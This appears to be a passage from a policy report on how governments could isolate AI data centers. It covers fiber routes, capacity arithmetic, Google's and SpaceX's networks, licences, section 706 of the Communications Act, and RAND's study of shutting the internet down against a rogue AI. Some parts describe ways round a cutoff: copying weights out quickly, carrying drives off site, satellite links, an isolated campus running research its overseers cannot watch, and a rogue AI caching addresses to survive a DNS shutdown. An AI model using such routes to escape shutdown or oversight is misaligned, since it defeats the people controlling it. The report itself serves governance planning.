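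Industry practice is a rough guide to the rest. Bill Major, FiberLight's chief executive, told Telecom Ramblings' *Industry Spotlight* (2025) that data centers no longer want a single route and are looking for a second and a third. One speaker on an industry panel put the minimum at four separate routes and four entrances, where cables enter the property. This is weak evidence of what Abilene has, because both statements are about what buyers ask for and Major sells fiber. Still, a site this expensive probably doesn't depend on only one or two cables.

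The number of routes also differs from the number of companies, because several carriers can lease strands in the same cable and one carrier can own several routes. A government could ask the companies for their maps, which would show both.

### Who would have to obey

For the campus to go dark, an order might have to reach four kinds of company:

- Carriers that sell capacity over their own equipment would have to switch off the campus's circuits.
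- Owners of dark fiber would have to send technicians to disconnect the strands.
- Lancium and Crusoe, which control the land and the buildings, would have to let officials in or unplug the cables themselves, and keep out any replacements.
- Oracle would have to close the connections between its cloud and the outside lines.

The state would not need every network company to cooperate, because any company that controls one section of a route can break the whole route. For example, Aureon (2026), a carrier in Iowa, announced a route between Ellendale, North Dakota, and Chicago that it delivered with two other network companies, Midco and t3 Broadband. Any of the three that controls a section could presumably stop the traffic on that route. But traffic can use a parallel route instead, so the state would have to break every one.

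A government could therefore order every outside company to disconnect the campus, or order the one or two companies inside that handle all the cables to do it. The second approach needs fewer orders and is less likely to miss a cable. But Crusoe and Oracle make money when the campus is online, so they have more reason than an outside carrier to comply slowly or go to court.

The owner of dark fiber has no circuit to switch off, but a long route can be disconnected at its amplifiers, which it needs because light weakens as it travels. Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI* describes a 622-mile dark-fiber route from Oregon to Nevada with 13 amplifier sites, about one every 45 miles, all of which Zayo owns. A technician with a key to one of those sites could unplug a customer without digging anything up.

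An unexpected company may also hold the lease. Fierce Network's *Zayo confirms Nvidia as its new 'monster' customer* reported that Nvidia, which designs AI chips, is leasing long-haul fiber itself. An order naming only the carriers serving OpenAI could miss strands that a chip supplier or cloud company had leased and was willing to share.

The order would also have to keep other users in the area connected. According to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026), Microsoft acquired a planned extension of the Abilene site and is building its own data center there. Zayo designed its route to serve up to 401 community institutions. If officials cut whole cables instead of disconnecting particular strands, they could also take schools and a rival AI company offline.

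### How much capacity a text service needs

Text takes up very little room on a modern fiber connection. A token of English text is about four characters long, or four bytes. Suppose that a million people are receiving answers at the same moment, at 50 tokens a second each. The site then has to send:

1,000,000 users × 50 tokens per second × 4 bytes × 8 bits = 1.6 billion bits per second

That is 1.6 gigabits a second. A real service also sends addresses, labels and encryption data with each small piece of an answer. If these bring the total to 150 bytes per token, the same million users need 60 gigabits a second.

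Carriers now sell large connections in channels of 400 gigabits a second, and one pair of fibers can carry dozens of channels. The text service would use 15% of one channel. Even at a very wasteful 1,000 bytes per token, it would just fit in that channel.

The result depends most on the number of users. If each of OpenAI's 900 million weekly users spent ten minutes a week receiving text, an average of about 900,000 would be receiving it at any moment. A million is therefore a reasonable guess for ChatGPT's average, although the number would be higher in busy hours, and Abilene handles only part of the load. Prompts travel in the other direction and can be longer than the answers. If each of the million users sent 100,000 tokens of documents or code every minute, at four bytes a token, incoming traffic would be about 53 gigabits a second. This would fit too, since a channel normally carries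 its full rate in both directions.

AI sites buy far more capacity than this. Midco (2026) agreed to supply more than 500 channels of 400 gigabits a second, or 200 terabits a second, between Ellendale and Chicago to support an AI site. The text service for a million users would use 0.03% of that. Midco spread the channels over two routes. If each carries half, a government that cut one would leave 100 terabits a second. There seems to be no public figure for Abilene's capacity.

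Images and video account for some of the difference. If each of the million users received a two-megabyte image every minute, the site would need about 267 gigabits a second. Streaming video to each user at five megabits a second would take five terabits a second, or 13 channels.

Training a model across several sites can need even more network capacity. HyperFrame Research analyst Ron Westfall said in IEEE ComSoc's *Big Fiber's $250M financing deal to buildout dark fiber routes* (2026) that power grid limits are pushing companies to spread their computing over several campuses and join them with dark fiber. Nvidia sells networking equipment for this and says it can work over hundreds of kilometers. In a common arrangement, each site trains on different data, and the sites regularly combine their changes to the model's weights.

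For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one full set of changes is two terabytes. Sending it takes 40 seconds over a single channel but could take less than a tenth of a second over 500. If the sites combined their changes every few seconds over a single channel, the chips would spend most of their time waiting. Engineers can compress the changes or have the sites exchange them less often, but this may make training less efficient.

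A partial cut may therefore leave a text service running if the developer rations images, stops video and gives up on training across sites. One overlooked fiber pair could carry the text traffic of a million users many times over, and Zayo is installing at least 1,728 fibers, or 864 pairs, on popular routes.

The same gap would let the developer move its model. It could send a trillion-weight model through one 400-gigabit channel in 40 seconds, or over an ordinary one-gigabit office connection in less than five hours. If a government announced a cutoff a day ahead, copies of the model would probably be at other sites before it took effect, if they weren't there already.

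### What stops when every cable is cut

If the state disconnected every cable, customers whose requests went to Abilene would lose service until OpenAI rerouted those requests. How quickly it could do that, and for how many customers, would depend on spare capacity at other sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven Stargate locations in the United States in April 2026. Abilene was the most advanced, and the other six were still under construction. OpenAI could also serve some users from sites outside Stargate, and perhaps keep a low-bandwidth satellite link to the Abilene campus.

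Subscribers would keep paying after Abilene's answers stopped, until they canceled or demanded refunds. Their charges pass between a billing system, a payment company and a bank, none of which needs to be in Abilene. Businesses that pay by the token would immediately stop paying for Abilene's output because they would no longer receive any.

Remote staff would lose their access. Oracle (2025) expected the campus and its nearby expansion to provide nearly 1,700 on-site jobs, but many of these are presumably in construction, power, cooling and repairs. The researchers who decide what to train mostly work elsewhere. OpenAI could fly some of them to Texas, but the loss of the network might also disable the tools they need, as it did for Facebook's engineers. Staff on site would still need to call an ambulance or coordinate with the grid operator, so the order would probably have to leave some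 telephone and control lines open, and someone would have to check that nobody used them for anything else.

The machines would also lose access to outside software and data. Programs often download code libraries during setup, and AI agents search the web or call other companies' services. Even a job that uses only local files can fail if it has to check a password or a software license with a server in another state. Some of the systems Oracle uses to assign machines to jobs may be outside Abilene. If so, running jobs might continue but staff might be unable to start new ones, unless Oracle had put copies of those systems on site.

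Cutting Abilene's fiber would disrupt the work it shares with other campuses, at both ends. IEEE ComSoc's *KT’s 800 Gbps “AI-Dedicated Lines” for AI Data-Center Interconnects* warns that losing the links between sites can stall distributed training, worsen inference and interrupt checkpointing (regularly saving a copy of a partly trained model). A training run that depended on Abilene could halt in another state, even though the order cut no cables there. The developer could restart it there from the last saved copy, but with fewer chips.

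### What could keep running

The campus would still have electricity if its fiber were cut. It connects to the Texas grid through the utility AEP Texas, according to Baxtel's *Lancium* page, and an on-site gas plant supports the first eight buildings. Lockwood, who keeps notes on large computing sites, describes the plant as backup with a capacity of 360.5 megawatts.

The layout also suits independent operation. Oracle designs this type of cluster to fit within a two-kilometer radius so that data moves quickly between chips, and it is deploying the design in Abilene with OpenAI. The eight planned buildings share one network. A training run that fits on the campus can therefore keep its heaviest traffic on local cables.

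A training run would need its data to be on site already, but text is compact. A collection of 20 trillion tokens takes up about 80 terabytes at four bytes per token, which fits on fewer than ten large hard drives. Images and video need much more space. If the developer had stored the data and checkpoints locally, the run could probably continue until it hit a fault that the people on site could not fix.

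Inference would also continue on the campus. Staff could use the models from local terminals and, more importantly, the models could work for each other. In automated AI research, models propose experiments, write and run the code, and use the results to decide what to try next. All of this can happen on one campus if the models, code and data are already there.

No one seems to have published a test of a large AI campus running with its fiber cut, so the argument that it could keep working is based on what each task requires. The argument is strongest for research whose results a computer can check without outside help, such as finding a training method that reaches the same accuracy with fewer chips. It is weaker for product work, where the developer needs to know what customers do with a model and whether they like it.

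### What isolated research would need from outside

People are probably the most important outside input. Someone has to choose the goals, notice when an automated experiment is producing nonsense and decide which results justify a large training run. The more of this the models can do themselves, the longer they could keep doing useful work without instructions, but the company would still want its own researchers to understand the results. A few dozen researchers living near the campus could do some of this work.

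Research also needs information from outside, including new papers, live websites and other companies' software. The developer could store a large library in advance, but it would lack any papers published after the cut, and agents trained only on saved copies of websites might do badly on live ones. The cut would also stop user feedback and any work by outside contractors who grade answers over the internet.

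Many of these inputs can arrive by road. A two-terabyte model fits on a pocket-sized drive, which can also bring in code, papers and instructions. An order to carriers does not stop a researcher from taking a drive through the gate. To contain a dangerous model, rather than deprive the company of customers, the state would have to cut the fiber and search people leaving the campus.

The remaining needs are replacement parts, fuel and money. Chips, cables and pumps fail, and a site this large presumably keeps spares, but not enough to last for years. A manager elsewhere can order the parts and pay the bills, so none of these needs requires a data connection at the campus.

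### Would isolation starve the company?

In Fierce Network's *FiberLight CEO*, Major said, "Power can get you a data center, but connectivity makes it useful." He was explaining why developers need his product, but his point also supports the case for isolation, because a data center that cannot reach customers earns nothing from them while its costs continue.

Those costs are large. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Abilene data center to cost $25.5 billion for 672 megawatts. At the same rate per megawatt, the existing campus would cost about $31 billion, or $17 million a day if its owners spread the cost over five years. This estimate is crude because buildings last longer than five years and newer chips have different prices. Part of the loss might also fall on Oracle rather than OpenAI, depending on what their contract provides if a government disconnects the site.

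A cutoff would not force the developer to leave its chips idle. The machines in Abilene can handle both training and inference, so once customers were gone, the developer could give their share of the computing to research. The cutoff could therefore increase research on the campus. That would be a bad result for a government worried about what the next model might be able to do, and worse if the developer's remote safety staff could no longer watch the experiments.

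Both arguments are probably right, but over different periods. In the first weeks, research could continue with little damage if the developer had prepared, and the developer could pay its bills from reserves and revenue from other sites. After several months, lost customers would make it harder to pay for chips and salaries, and the lack of outside feedback would make the research less useful. But if OpenAI had moved most of Abilene's customers to other campuses by then, the financial pressure might never become severe.

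Whether a cutoff makes sense therefore depends on what the government is demanding. If it wanted OpenAI to change a product, losing a major site might persuade the company to settle, especially when computing capacity is scarce and customers can switch to a rival. If it wanted research to stop, the company could continue that research during negotiations.

To stop the research itself, the state would have to get the machines turned off, either by ordering the operators to do it or by cutting the electricity. The gas plant's 360.5 megawatts is less than half of what the computing equipment can draw, before cooling. Losing the grid would therefore force a large reduction, but not a shutdown unless the gas stopped too. Texas has already used electricity to control new data centers. In 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to pause approvals for those seeking grid connections until the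 state had audited each project, Fierce Network reported. The order did not switch off any sites that already had power.

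## Google and SpaceX: developers with many sites and their own networks

Losing the Abilene campus would hurt OpenAI less if other campuses could serve the same customers. Google is better prepared for such a loss than most developers, because it has data centers on several continents and owns much of the network between them. SpaceX owns a worldwide satellite network, but its largest AI data centers are all in or near Memphis. Anthropic rents most of its computing from other companies. A government would need different orders for each company.

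### How a service survives the loss of a site

A developer can keep a copy of a finished model at every site with suitable chips. Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centers, according to Vox. Software checks which sites are responding and sends each new request to one of them, so a site that stops responding gets no new requests. People who were waiting for an answer from that site have to ask again, and an AI agent running there may lose hours of work unless the developer saved its progress elsewhere.

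The other sites also need enough spare capacity. Suppose a developer has *n* equal sites and normally uses a fraction *u* of their total capacity. After losing one site, the share of requests it can still serve is:

(*n* − 1) / (*n* × *u*), up to a maximum of 1

If a developer has five sites running at 80% of capacity and loses one, the other four can do all the work. If the sites were running at 90%, it has to turn away about 11% of requests. With only two sites at 90%, losing one means turning away 44%. The developer could reduce these losses by taking chips from training or limiting free users.

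Some customers' requests are harder to move to another site. A German hospital, for example, may have a contract that keeps its data inside the European Union, so the developer could not send the hospital's requests to Iowa without breaching the contract.

Amazon and Google both offer Claude to their cloud customers from data centers in several countries, so an order disconnecting one company would leave the other's service running. Anthropic also rents about 325,000 Nvidia chips at SpaceX's Memphis-area sites, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or about $41 million a day, and SpaceX could lose that rent if a government cut off the sites.

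### Google's data centers and cables

Google's cloud documentation shows roughly where its Gemini models run. In 2025, business customers could choose which region processed their requests, including Iowa, the Netherlands and Tokyo, or use a global option that let Google choose. Users of the ordinary Gemini app cannot choose, and Google does not appear to publish which data centers process their requests.

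Google also trains models across sites. Its technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes a training run that used several groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data center. Disconnecting one of those data centers could interrupt the whole run, as with Abilene.

In April 2025, when Google began selling businesses access to its private backbone, it described a network with 202 points of presence, 33 undersea cables and more than two million miles of fiber. One part of it carries traffic between data centers, and another connects the data centers to users. If outside carriers stopped serving one Google campus, its traffic could travel over Google's own network and join the public internet in another city. To isolate the campus, a government would have to order Google to disconnect it or send officials to unplug the cables.

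Google owns some of the undersea cables outright. Dunant runs from Virginia Beach to the French Atlantic coast, and Grace Hopper connects New York with Britain and Spain. Google designed Dunant to carry 250 terabits a second, more than the 200 terabits that Midco agreed to supply for an AI site in North Dakota.

If the United States closed the American ends of both cables, Google could send traffic through other companies' cables. Even if every transatlantic link failed, its European data centers could keep serving Europeans with the copies of Gemini they already held. Those data centers would receive no new models and would be hard for engineers in California to manage, but neither problem would necessarily stop the service in the first few days.

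### SpaceX's satellites compared with fiber

SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of Grok, in February 2026. Its main AI sites are Colossus in Memphis and Colossus II, which has data centers in Memphis and across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Together they provide about one gigawatt of computing power. The data centers are so close together that orders to a few local carriers might affect all of them. SpaceX also rents some computing from cloud companies, so Grok might keep running in a reduced form if these sites were cut off.

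The satellites might let SpaceX bypass those carriers. Starlink had about 9,600 satellites at the end of March 2026, and SpaceX puts their combined downlink capacity, the rate at which they can send data to users, at more than 700 terabits a second. Midco's order for one AI site equals more than a quarter of that.

Memphis could use only a small part of the total, because most of the satellites are over other places at any moment. The average satellite can send about 73 gigabits a second. If 50 are within range of Memphis, a rough estimate from their number and altitude, they could together send about 3.6 terabits a second, as much as nine of the 400-gigabit channels that carriers sell on fiber. Homes and businesses across the region already use some of this capacity.

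These figures are for data sent down from satellites, while a data center would mostly need to send data up. The network must be able to send up large amounts too, because much of what a satellite sends to a home first reaches it from a ground station. SpaceX could build ground stations beside its data centers. Text for a million users, at the 60 gigabits a second estimated for Abilene, would then use less than 2% of the regional capacity. Video would be much harder, and the satellites could not replace the fiber that connects campuses for training.

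More than 23,000 lasers connect Starlink's satellites to one another, so the satellites could carry the answers from Memphis to a ground station outside the United States and onto the internet there. Starlink's 10.3 million subscribers could receive the answers directly.

SpaceX does not seem to have built such a backup. In its filing, it warns investors that the AI business relies on outside telecommunications and bandwidth providers, and that a disruption in their services could cause outages. If a government cut the fiber without warning, SpaceX would probably need time to install equipment before the satellites could help much.

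The satellites may soon matter more. SpaceX planned to begin launching a new version in the second half of 2026. Each satellite would have a capacity of one terabit a second, and each launch would carry up to 60 of them. Twelve full launches would add about as much capacity as the whole network had in March. But even 50 of the new satellites within range of Memphis would supply only a quarter of the capacity Midco is providing by fiber.

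SpaceX also wants to put AI chips in orbit, starting as early as 2028. These chips would have no campus fiber for a state to cut, but people on the ground would still need radio links to reach the models. SpaceX acknowledges that nobody has operated such a system before and that the plan depends on approvals for up to a million satellites.

### Licenses, launches and contracts

A company that owns its network still needs permission to run it. Governments control several things that Google or SpaceX would find hard to replace:

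| What a government controls | Which government | What would happen if the company lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Cable landing licenses | The country at each end | The cable could not lawfully operate there, but traffic could use other cables |
| Spectrum licenses | The United States, and each country where Starlink has customers | Lawful satellite service in that country would end |
| Ground stations | The country where each one stands | Satellites would have to pass data to stations elsewhere |
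| Launch licenses | Mainly the United States | New satellites could not go up, but those in orbit would keep working |
| Government contracts | Mainly the United States | The company would lose revenue and the government would lose the service |

The United States has used cable licensing to change Google's plans. Google and Facebook had backed a cable from Los Angeles to Hong Kong, and much of it was already on the seabed when a committee of security agencies advised regulators in June 2020 to refuse the Hong Kong connection. The companies gave up that connection and used the branches to Taiwan and the Philippines instead. Refusing a new license is easier than revoking an existing one, however. A 1921 law lets the government revoke a landing license for national security, but only after notice and a hearing.

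A dispute in Brazil tested more directly whether threatening a license works. In August 2024, a Supreme Court judge ordered carriers to block the social network X, which Elon Musk owned, and froze Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts to cover X's fines. Starlink told the telecommunications regulator that it would not block X until it got its money back. Officials warned that Starlink could lose its license, and it complied within days. The frozen accounts may have mattered as much as the license, but either way Brazil put pressure on one of Musk's companies through another. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) lists Brazil among the outside entanglements that could threaten SpaceX's government business.

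The United States could do the same to SpaceX on a larger scale. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI business lost $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million, while its Starlink business made an operating profit of $1.2 billion, so a threat to Starlink would probably have worried the company more than a threat to Grok's fiber. The Memphis sites have since become much more expensive to lose, because Anthropic's rent at the full rate comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, more than Starlink's first-quarter revenue. A regulator that used a spectrum license to settle an argument about an AI model might also lose in court.

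Withholding launch permits would be too slow to settle an urgent dispute. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses SpaceX's launches and can keep a rocket on the ground while the company investigates an accident, as it has after several Starship test flights. But a Starlink satellite lasts about five years, so if SpaceX could not launch replacements, it would lose only about a fifth of the network each year.

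Canceling contracts would hurt the government too. In 2025 SpaceX launched 11 of the 12 larger national security missions and all five American missions that took crew or cargo to the International Space Station. When President Trump suggested ending Musk's contracts in June 2025, Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts. He withdrew the threat within hours, and the main contracts continued. The government probably has more power than SpaceX in such a dispute, but if it used all of that power it would lose access to space for a while.

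### RAND's study of a global internet shutdown

The hardest case is an AI system that has copies everywhere and no owner to negotiate with. Vermeer (2025) examined this case for RAND, an American research organization, in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. Vermeer assumed that the system had spread or was about to spread around the world, and that it threatened human well-being and the survival of the United States government. Vermeer considered only responses that might have a global effect and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. One was to shut down the internet to stop the system from making more copies of itself or coordinating the existing ones.

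Vermeer looked at three ways to do this. The first uses route announcements. The largest networks, called Tier 1 providers, connect to the whole internet through agreements with one another. If they all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the United States would need to control nearly all of them at once, and many are based abroad. Monitoring systems might also detect the withdrawals and automatically reverse or filter them. Forcing only the American providers to withdraw their routes might cut the United States off from everyone else, which would leave copies of the system running on both sides.

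Vermeer also considered an attack on the cryptographic certificates that some networks use to check route announcements. An attacker who revoked a large provider's certificate could make other networks reject its routes. Five regional registries are at the top of this system, so an attacker would need to control fewer organizations. However, the method works only on networks that use the certificates this way, and few do.

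The second approach is to disable DNS at its top level. Twelve organizations operate the 13 root servers, which direct lookups to the right part of the naming system. DNS is the more practical target politically because nine of these organizations are based in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But the operators run nearly 2,000 copies of the servers around the world, and other machines store the answers they need most often. Vermeer estimates that most lookups would fail after about a day. A capable AI system could avoid this by saving numerical addresses in advance.

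The third approach is to physically disable the internet's infrastructure. There are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and more than 1,000 internet exchange points, which are buildings where many networks meet. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. But disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer calls it physically impossible in any useful amount of time. Satellites and private connections would remain, including the private fiber and undersea cables that large technology companies use to bypass the exchanges.

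An internet shutdown would do enormous damage to everyone else, because banks, traffic control, emergency services, industrial equipment and armed forces all use it. The people trying to remove the AI system would also have to coordinate without the internet, and a successful shutdown would only contain the system without removing it. *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (Schneier on Security, 2025) points out that technically skilled people sometimes find ways around a shutdown, so a very capable AI system would presumably be among the last to lose access.

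Vermeer concludes that the existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably. This conclusion comes from a preliminary analysis rather than a test, and it depends partly on how capable the AI system is. A weaker system that relied on ordinary domain names might be much easier to disrupt. But the argument about collateral damage applies whatever the system's abilities, and the brief shutdowns in Egypt and Afghanistan support it.

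### Why a company is easier to stop

A company such as Google or SpaceX is a much easier target than the system Vermeer imagined. Its data centers are huge, fixed and on public maps. It uses known internet addresses, and a court can fine or jail its managers. The company also wants to keep its customers, bank accounts and licenses, so it has reasons to obey that a rogue AI would lack.

The state can also use local measures, such as separating part of a network or cutting the electricity to data centers. Vermeer left these out of the study because they would not have a global effect, but notes that less destructive options would probably be better than using nuclear explosions to damage electronics if authorities could identify specific targets. Authorities can usually identify such targets when they are dealing with a company.

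A company has some protections that a rogue AI system would lack. It can ask a judge to suspend an order, and hospitals or banks that use its models may complain on its behalf.

The difference would also disappear if someone stole the model's weights or the company published them, as DeepSeek does with its models. A government that wants to keep the problem easier therefore has to act before either happens. It should also avoid giving the company reasons to spread copies quickly, which a public threat to cut off a campus might do.

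### What one government can do alone

Acting alone, the United States could order Google's managers in California to disable Gemini, and their staff could turn it off remotely in Tokyo and the Netherlands. The government could also disconnect American data centers and close the American ends of undersea cables.

If Google refused, the foreign data centers would be harder to stop. American officials cannot enter a Dutch building or order a Dutch carrier to cut its fiber, so they would need the Dutch government's help. That government might agree if it thought the model was dangerous. But if it thought Washington was only trying to win a commercial dispute, it might prefer to keep a service that Dutch hospitals and companies used.

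SpaceX is more exposed to the United States, despite its satellites, because its main AI data centers, headquarters and principal launch sites are there. Foreign ground stations could receive data from Memphis only through a working transmitter in Memphis, which American officials could have unplugged. Iran had to jam Starlink because the company and its satellites were beyond its control, but the United States would not have that problem.

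Other countries have much less power over either company. Japan could disconnect Google's data centers in Tokyo or revoke Starlink's license, but Google could serve Japanese users from elsewhere unless Japan blocked that traffic too.

Even so, stopping a developer's foreign sites would take far less cooperation than shutting down the internet. A government would need help from the few countries that host the developer's large data centers and any others where the developer could quickly rent enough chips to replace them. Vermeer argues that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, because there may be no time to start during one.

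## United States powers to order carriers to disconnect

The US government could cut off a campus on American soil without another country's help, but it would need a law that lets it order carriers to disconnect someone. The closest existing law is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the President close communications facilities during a war or a threat of war. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates carriers, has also asked whether to stop American carriers from connecting to certain Chinese companies, including their data centers. Neither measure was written for American AI developers, and the government would probably struggle to use either against one.

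### Closing wires and closing radio stations

Section 706, in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, treats wires and radio differently. Congress added the power over wires in January 1942, seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Before the government can use it, the President must proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States" and consider its use necessary for national security and defense. The government may then "cause the closing of any facility or station for wire communication" and remove the equipment, or it may instead take control of the facility or suspend the FCC's rules for it.

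The grounds for closing radio stations are wider and much easier to meet, since they include "public peril or disaster or other national emergency". Presidents have declared dozens of national emergencies since the 1970s, many of them to impose sanctions on foreign governments.

Fiber falls under the wire power and satellite links under the radio power. If SpaceX put Starlink ground stations beside its Memphis data centers, the President might be able to close them after proclaiming an ordinary emergency. The fiber, which carries far more traffic, would stay connected unless the President proclaimed a war or a threat of one. Congress amended the radio power in 1951 to refer to equipment "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles", and SpaceX could argue that this phrase limits which stations the President may close.

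Commentators often merge the two triggers, which makes an internet shutdown look easier to order than it is. Brookings' 2020 commentary *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat* says a president needs only the "interest of the national security" to shut down telephone networks or the internet, and omits the proclamation of war. Opderbeck's 2012 law review article *Cybersecurity and Executive Power* quotes the radio wording while discussing a claim about wires.

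Still, the war requirement is fairly easy to meet. The President can issue the proclamation without a declaration of war from Congress, and a threat of war is enough. The United States was bombing Iran in March 2026, so a proclamation then would have been plausible. The statute also doesn't require the facility to have any connection to the enemy, only that the President think it necessary to close it. But judges would have good reason to be suspicious if a president proclaimed a threat of war just after a developer had refused a safety inspection.

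### Time limits, compensation and penalties

The power over wires ends six months after the war or threat does, or on an earlier date that Congress chooses. For section 706, Congress treated World War II as lasting until 25 July 1947, almost two years after Japan surrendered, and a threat of war may have no clear end. Under the statute, Congress sets the earlier date by concurrent resolution, which the President does not sign. A 1983 Supreme Court decision, *INS v. Chadha*, suggests that Congress can no longer end a president's powers this way and would have to pass a law, which the President could veto.

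Under the U.S. Code, the government must pay the owners of a facility it takes over. The President sets the amount, and owners who think it too low receive 75% of it and can sue for more. The statute doesn't provide compensation if the government closes a facility without taking it over. Owners could then sue under the Constitution, which requires compensation when the government takes private property, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). It held that the government owed nothing to the owners of gold mines it had ordered to close during World War II, because it had not taken possession of the mines.

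A government seeking leverage would therefore have a financial reason to close a developer's connections rather than take them over. The difference in cost would be considerable at a campus like Abilene, which costs its owners roughly $17 million a day.

The fines for disobeying are small. A company that willfully ignores an order faces a fine of up to $5,000 under section 706, or about 25 seconds of the Abilene campus's costs. A general sentencing law raises the maximum to at least $200,000, or about 17 minutes of those costs. But the people responsible can go to prison for up to a year, or up to 20 years if they meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country. Executives would presumably worry more about prison and the carrier's licenses than about the fine.

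Section 706 gives legal protection to a carrier that prioritizes important messages on the President's orders in wartime, but not to one that disconnects a customer. A carrier that did so would probably argue that the order excused it from its contract, and Congress might also protect it afterwards. When customers sued telephone companies for helping with warrantless surveillance after the September 11 attacks, Congress gave the companies immunity and the courts upheld it, as Opderbeck recounts. American carriers therefore have some reason to obey first and resolve the legal questions later, as Egypt's did in 2011.

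### Does the power over wires reach the internet?

In 2010 the Senate's homeland security committee stated in its report on a cybersecurity bill that section 706 lets the President take over wire communications and "shut a network down". Brookings relies on this passage, while Opderbeck calls it a dramatic and unprecedented claim of authority. The report is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1942, because it was written 68 years later. Critics were also accusing such bills of creating an internet "kill switch", so the bill's supporters had a reason to say that the President already had one.

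Opderbeck argues that the section concerns equipment the FCC already regulates, because it lets the President suspend the FCC's rules for that equipment. Read literally, the radio wording would cover every device that runs on electricity, which Congress presumably did not intend. In 2009 the FCC was unsure how much authority it had over internet-based services. That authority depended partly on whether the services were "telecommunications services", like ordinary telephone calls, or "information services", which the FCC regulates much less.

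This argument is weaker for wires. The provision mentions the FCC's rules only where it lets the President suspend or amend them, and the power to close "any facility" is in a separate clause. The Communications Act also defines wire communication broadly, as the transmission of "writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds" by wire, cable or a similar connection, together with the facilities and services incidental to it. A fiber line carrying a chatbot's answers easily fits this definition, however the FCC classifies internet access.

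The wartime precedents help the government somewhat. In 1918 Congress passed a resolution that let the President take over telephone and telegraph systems. In 1919 the Supreme Court held in *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* that the resolution gave him complete control, even over the price of local calls. But the resolution covered running the lines rather than closing them. During World War II, President Roosevelt's order under section 706 allowed the government to close or take control of a radio station only if that was essential to defense and to the successful conduct of the war. No president appears to have used section 706 to disconnect part of the internet, so the courts have not had to decide whether it allows that.

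Congress has considered both expanding and removing the President's power. The Cybersecurity Act of 2009, a bill by Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe, would have let the President order any "critical infrastructure" network disconnected in the interest of national security. The bill did not require a war or set a time limit, so it would have suited an order against one data center much better than section 706 does. After an outcry, a Senate committee weakened the provision, and the bill never became law.

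In 2020 Senator Rand Paul and others introduced the Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act, which would have stopped presidents from using section 706 to cut off internet access. That bill also failed, but most bills do, so its failure is weak evidence of what Congress wants. Its sponsors evidently thought the existing power was broad enough to worry about.

If the President validly proclaimed a war or threat of war, a court would probably accept that the section covers carriers' internet lines. It is much less clear that the section covers everything attached to those lines.

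### Is a data center a "facility for wire communication"?

The President may close only facilities "for wire communication", and an AI campus exists mainly to compute. Government lawyers could point out that the buildings contain routers and optical equipment, and that the Act's definition includes facilities incidental to transmission. The developer would reply that, on this reading, any office with a telephone would be a communications facility, and in wartime the President could close almost any business in the country. A court would probably try to avoid that result.

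The government might not need to win this argument, because it could order carriers to close their own equipment, such as the terminal that serves the campus or the amplifiers along a long fiber route. These are plainly facilities for wire communication. The section also covers privately owned lines, such as Google's own fiber, because it refers to any facility in the United States, not only those of carriers.

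An order limited to communications equipment would leave the chips running, so it would not stop the developer's research. It would also have to leave other companies on the same cables connected, but the statute refers to closing a facility rather than disconnecting one customer. Government lawyers would presumably argue that the power to close a whole facility includes the power to close part of it.

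### How a developer might fight an order

A developer challenging a disconnection order would probably begin with a free speech argument. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court gave the internet more protection than broadcasting, partly because the internet lacked broadcasting's long history of government regulation. Cutting off a chatbot would keep its users from receiving information and stop lawful uses along with dangerous ones.

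The government could answer that it was responding to what a model could do rather than to anything people had said with it. The Supreme Court accepted a national security argument in January 2025, when it upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. A president using a 1942 law against an American company would have a weaker case, because Congress had passed the TikTok law with that app in mind and the app's owner was foreign.

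The government's motive would also matter. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not pressure private companies into cutting ties with an organization to punish its speech. A president who had publicly promised to reconnect a developer in exchange for an unrelated concession would have trouble arguing that the disconnection was necessary for national defense, and a clearer threat would give the developer stronger evidence in court.

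The developer could also argue that Congress may not give a president so much discretion. Opderbeck found that courts usually reject this argument in national security cases, but some of their reasons would not help the government here. One appeals court upheld the Secretary of State's power to designate terrorist organizations partly because those organizations could challenge the designation in court, and section 706 sets up no such procedure. Another court observed that the argument is weaker when a law draws on the President's powers over foreign relations, which have less to do with a dispute between the federal government and a company in San Francisco.

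The President also could not easily ignore the statute's limits. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Section 706 provides such authority, so a president who followed its terms would be in a stronger position than Truman was. Closing fiber lines after proclaiming only an ordinary emergency would fall outside those terms.

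Courts might still be reluctant to decide whether a threat of war was real. In *Dakota Central*, the Supreme Court declined to judge whether wartime conditions had required the takeover of the telephone lines, treating that as a matter for the President. A judge today could likewise defer to the President on the proclamation but still decide that a data center is not a communications facility.

Carriers could probably go to court as well. In 2008 a surveillance court allowed an unnamed service provider to challenge a government directive because the provider bore the burden of carrying it out, though the provider lost. The outcome for the developer would depend heavily on whether a judge suspended the order during the case. Without a suspension, the developer could win after a year but have already lost its customers.

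### The FCC's proposal to isolate Chinese companies

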